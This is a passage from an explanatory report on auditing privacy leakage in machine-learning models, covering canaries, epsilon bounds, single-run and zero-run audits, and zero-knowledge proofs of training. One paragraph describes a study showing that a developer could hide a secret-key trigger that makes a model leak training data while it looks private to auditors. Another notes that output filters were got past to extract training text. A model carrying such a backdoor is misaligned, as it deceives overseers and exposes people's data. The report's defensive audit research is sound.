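A pass is therefore most reassuring if the canaries are easier to memorise than any real record, because a model that did not retain the canaries probably retained less of the real data. If the canaries are harder to memorise than some patients' records, a pass gives little evidence about whether the model memorised those records.

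Canaries can also make the model worse. In the main experiment, Mitchell and colleagues planted each canary ten times, which replaced 6.4% of the training data. They did this to get clear statistics, and they suggest using fewer in practice. They also recommend planting canaries in the training run that produces the final model, so that the audit applies to the model people will use rather than a separately trained copy.

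The same researchers used canaries to audit synthetic data. They generated 100,000 emails from each fine-tuned model, trained a second model on those emails alone, and tested the second model for the original canaries. The researchers could tell from it which canaries had been in the original training data, and it reproduced parts of some. The leakage was much weaker than from the fine-tuned model, so publishing only synthetic data gave partial protection.

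### Turning an attack's success into a bound on epsilon

Differential privacy limits how well any membership attack can do, so a successful attack shows that epsilon can't be very small. If the allowance δ is negligible, the limit can be rearranged as:

ε ≥ ln(true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate)

If an attack has a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the ratio of the two rates is 50. The natural logarithm of 50 is about 3.9, so ε must be at least about 3.9, before allowing for sampling error. This result would disprove a claim by the developers that ε = 2, but it would be consistent with a claim that ε = 8.

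Sampling error can change the bound on epsilon a lot. Suppose the auditor tested 1,000 training records and 1,000 other records, and the attack flagged 50 of the training records and one of the others. One false positive is too few to measure a rate of 0.1% precisely, so the auditor could claim with 95% confidence only that epsilon was at least about 1.9. With 100,000 records in each group and the same rates, the bound would be about 3.7.

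An AUC doesn't provide this kind of bound as directly, which is another reason to report true-positive rates at low false-positive rates, as Baidoo and Diboo recommend. A low bound may mean that the model leaks little, that the attack was weak, or that the auditor tested too few records.

### Auditing in a single training run

The traditional way to estimate these rates is to train the model hundreds of times, with and without a particular record. Few laboratories could afford this for a large model. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) showed how to get a valid bound by training the model once.

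The auditor chooses a set of records and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor scores each record, for example by how much the model's prediction error on it fell during training. The auditor then guesses that the highest-scoring records were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and makes no guess about the rest.

If training satisfies differential privacy with a negligible δ, each guess can be right with a probability of at most:

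e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 1)

The auditor's expected accuracy can be at most 73% at ε = 1 and 98.2% at ε = 4. If the auditor made 1,000 guesses and got 900 right, this limit would imply an epsilon of at least 2.2, or about 2.0 after allowing for sampling error. Other researchers had already tested many records in one training run, but had to assume the results were independent. Steinke and colleagues proved that the method works without that assumption.

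They tested it on an image classifier trained on 50,000 small photographs from a public dataset called CIFAR-10, with 5,000 canaries.

| Epsilon guaranteed by the mathematics | Lower bound found by the audit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 |

At ε = 8, the canaries reduced the classifier's accuracy from 78% to 76%. The true privacy loss lies somewhere between the two columns. Part of the gap comes from the audit method. In a simulation with 100,000 records and a known ε of 4.38, the method's best bound was about 2.7. The bound is conservative for ordinary training methods because its proof must also cover unlikely ones that occasionally reveal many records at once.

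The results in the table also required "white-box" access. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) defines this as full access to the weights and to the changes calculated for them throughout training, including the ability to insert artificial ones. A "black-box" auditor can only add records to the training data and examine the finished model. Steinke and colleagues' bounds were much looser with black-box access, especially when the model also trained on many records outside the audit.

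Later work has tried to close this gap. Panda and colleagues used their canaries in a black-box, single-run audit of a language model trained at ε = 4 and found a lower bound on ε of about 1. They describe it as the first audit of a language model to find a meaningful bound under such restrictions. *UniAud* (2025) warns that such black-box audits are still much looser than white-box ones and may understate the real risk. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats each coin flip as a message sent through a noisy channel to work out when a single run can provide enough evidence. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) proves that canary scores approach a normal distribution over many training steps, so an auditor can estimate from one run what an earlier method needed thousands of runs to estimate.

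### Auditing a model that already exists

An auditor cannot add canaries to the training data after a model has been trained. *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers* (Rossi et al., 2025) proposes using random strings already in the data, such as cryptographic keys and shortened web addresses. An auditor can generate any number of new strings in the same format and check whether the model favours the real ones. This could work for a model trained on a laboratory's code and computer logs, but a human genome contains no similar strings.

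Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, compare records known to be in the training data with records known not to be. The two groups may differ in ways unrelated to the model. Differences in date, for example, made some tests of language models misleading.

To correct for this, Cebere and colleagues first measure how well a separate program can distinguish the two groups without using the model. They then discount the auditor's correct guesses accordingly. They tested this on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, with machine-written text as the comparison group. They measured leakage with μ, an alternative to epsilon for which zero means no leakage. After 150 passes over the data, the uncorrected audit gave μ = 1.86 and the corrected one gave between 0.67 and 0.76. If these were the true values of μ, the best possible membership attacks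 would have AUCs of about 0.9 and 0.7.

The correction fails if the groups have too little in common. When Cebere and colleagues used Enron emails as training records and spam emails as the comparison, a program could separate the two groups with an AUC of about 0.98 without using any model. The corrected bound fell to zero. This result shows that the comparison could not reveal whether the model leaked, and it is not evidence that the model was safe.

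### Proving how a model was trained

A developer can also prove that it trained a model with differential privacy by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a calculation was correct without revealing the data used in it. *PAC to the Future* (2026) describes one such system, Confidential-DPproof. After training, an auditor checks the proof and learns that the developer used the promised private method, without seeing the data or the model.

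Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024) introduced the system in *Confidential-DPproof* and used it to train a CIFAR-10 classifier with 91% accuracy and a certified epsilon of 0.55, which took about 100 hours. A later system, *VeriDP*, produces a proof for each weight update, covering the calculation of each record's effect, the limit on that effect's size, the averaging and the added noise.

These proofs are slow because the developer has to prove nearly every step of training. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid this for some simple models by proving instead that the final weights are close to the best possible ones, which is easier. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, verification took 3 hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for the earlier approach. But the method works only for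 convex problems, in which training can't get stuck in a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Training a large neural network is not a convex problem, so the method can't yet certify a scientific foundation model.

Special hardware might reduce the computation needed for proofs. Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory and sign a statement identifying the program. An auditor could check the signature instead of a long mathematical proof, but would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody had broken the protection. Security researchers have broken it in several earlier designs.

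Even a perfect proof covers only what the developer set out to prove. Proving a differential privacy guarantee for each record doesn't establish one for each person, or for a secret that many records reveal together. The proof also can't show that the developer removed duplicates or chose an epsilon low enough for the data.

### Whether only a formal guarantee can verify that a model is safe

Bell and colleagues give the best argument for relying on formal guarantees. They prove that a dishonest developer could hide a trigger in a model or training service that makes it reveal the training data to anyone with a secret key. To everyone else, it would behave exactly like a properly private one. An auditor limited to queries could not tell the difference, however many they sent, unless they could forge a digital signature. A query-only audit therefore can't verify any differential privacy guarantee.

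This matters most when the auditor has reason to distrust the developer, as a regulator or a foreign partner might. A university laboratory is unlikely to sabotage its own model, but it may make mistakes. *UniAud* points out that an error in any step of private training can increase the real risk. The theorem would still be correct, but it would not describe the code the laboratory ran.

An audit can reveal errors in the code or mathematics behind a privacy guarantee, even if the auditor doesn't know where the error is. If the audit's lower bound on epsilon is higher than the epsilon the developers claim, then either there is such an error or the result is due to chance in the sampling. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* describes a method that detected privacy violations in flawed versions of private algorithms.

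Audits can also miss serious errors. In Steinke and colleagues' experiments, an audit gave a lower bound of 1.8 on ε for a model whose true guarantee was ε = 4. That audit would have exposed a mistaken claim of ε = 1 but not one of ε = 2, even though the true value was twice as large.

A proof of training would catch many coding errors, because it checks the calculations that took place. But if the developers used the wrong formula to calculate epsilon, the proof could certify the wrong number, and a test might be the only way to notice. Developers therefore need a formal guarantee to claim that leakage is below some limit, and tests to check that the claim is justified. Mitchell and colleagues similarly call a low result in an audit "a necessary but often insufficient condition" for privacy and encourage developers to use differential privacy as well.

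Most of the scientific models tested so far have no formal privacy guarantee. For these models, an auditor can report which attacks failed, how many times, and what access the testers had, but can't state a maximum amount of leakage.

### Canaries, near-copies and clearances

Realistic canaries are hard to make for scientific data. An email can be slightly odd and still be realistic, but if a protein or crystal breaks the rules of chemistry, the model may memorize it only because it is impossible. A canary may also teach the model something false. For example, a fake patient with a rare reaction to a drug could affect the advice a medical model gives about real patients.

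The random canaries that Nemecek and colleagues planted look nothing like a human genome. Mitchell and colleagues' results suggest that a model fine-tuned with LoRA might memorise a more natural sequence better than a random one, in which case random canaries would understate the risk. A realistic canary would need a plausible combination of variants that belongs to no real person. But if it were too plausible, the model could predict much of it from general patterns, and a match would be weak evidence of memorisation.

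Similar records also make it hard to tell which records a model was trained on. Before planting passages in the training data for their language models, Wei and colleagues removed 7,540 web documents that matched those passages, less than 0.002% of the total. Nobody could do the same for a realistic human DNA canary, because nearly all human DNA would match it.

Near-copies can also hide a leak when they are split between the training data and the comparison group. Cebere and colleagues describe a collection of wildlife photographs in which automatic cameras took several nearly identical pictures of the same animal. If one picture is in the training data and the next is in the comparison group, the model may respond to both as if it had been trained on them. The auditor then sees little difference between the groups and reports little leakage, even if the model has memorised the animal. The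 same could happen with neighbouring slices of a brain scan, successive snapshots of a simulation, or the genomes of two sisters. Auditors can avoid some of this by keeping all the records from one patient, family or experiment in the same group, if they know which records belong together.

Tests of DNA models can give conflicting results, so Nemecek and colleagues combine three tests into a "maximum vulnerability score", which reflects the worst result. This is safer than an average, in which good results on two tests can offset a bad result on the third. But choosing the worst of several results makes a false alarm more likely. Steinke and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own work, because they tried different numbers of guesses and reported the highest bound. They suggest choosing the settings on one set of observations and running the audit on another.

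The auditor may also need permission to see the data. Shamsabadi and colleagues note that to get a better estimate after training, a developer has to share some data and intermediate versions of the model with the auditor. Access to classified data would require a clearance and a need to know. For export-controlled data, the auditor's nationality could matter, and access to NIH's controlled genomes would require NIH's approval. These rules limit who can do the audit and may prevent the auditor from publishing enough detail for anyone else to check it.

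Canaries help a little, because they contain no secrets and an outsider can write and inspect them. But someone still has to test the model for them, and the model may be as restricted as its training data. A zero-knowledge proof would help more, since an auditor without clearance could check it. Such proofs would be especially useful for classified and proprietary data, if researchers can make them work for large models.

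### Filters, fine-tuning and later attacks

Developers sometimes respond to a leak by filtering the model's answers. A filter can block an exact copy of a training record, but the record remains in the weights. The filter may miss a reworded patient note, a DNA sequence with a few changed bases, or a crystal described from a different angle. Ahmed and colleagues recovered long passages from commercial language models despite their safeguards. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter, so an audit of a filtered service doesn't show whether the weights are safe to release.

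Fine-tuning can also make an earlier audit out of date. A scientific model might pass an audit and then start to reveal old training records after a user fine-tunes it for a new task, much as Liu and colleagues' language models began to reproduce books. If the user fine-tunes the model on new controlled data, the original audit does not cover those records.

Differential privacy handles later changes to the model better, because the guarantee for the original records still holds after fine-tuning on other data, though the new records need their own guarantee.

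A model that passes an audit can later fail a new attack, even if nobody has changed the model. Panda and colleagues raised the detection rate from 4.2% to 49.6% by designing better canaries, without more access to the model. About 15 months later, Mitchell and colleagues found leakage that one of those designs missed. A laboratory therefore needs to repeat the audit when a better method appears, though a failure is much harder to act on once the laboratory has published the weights.
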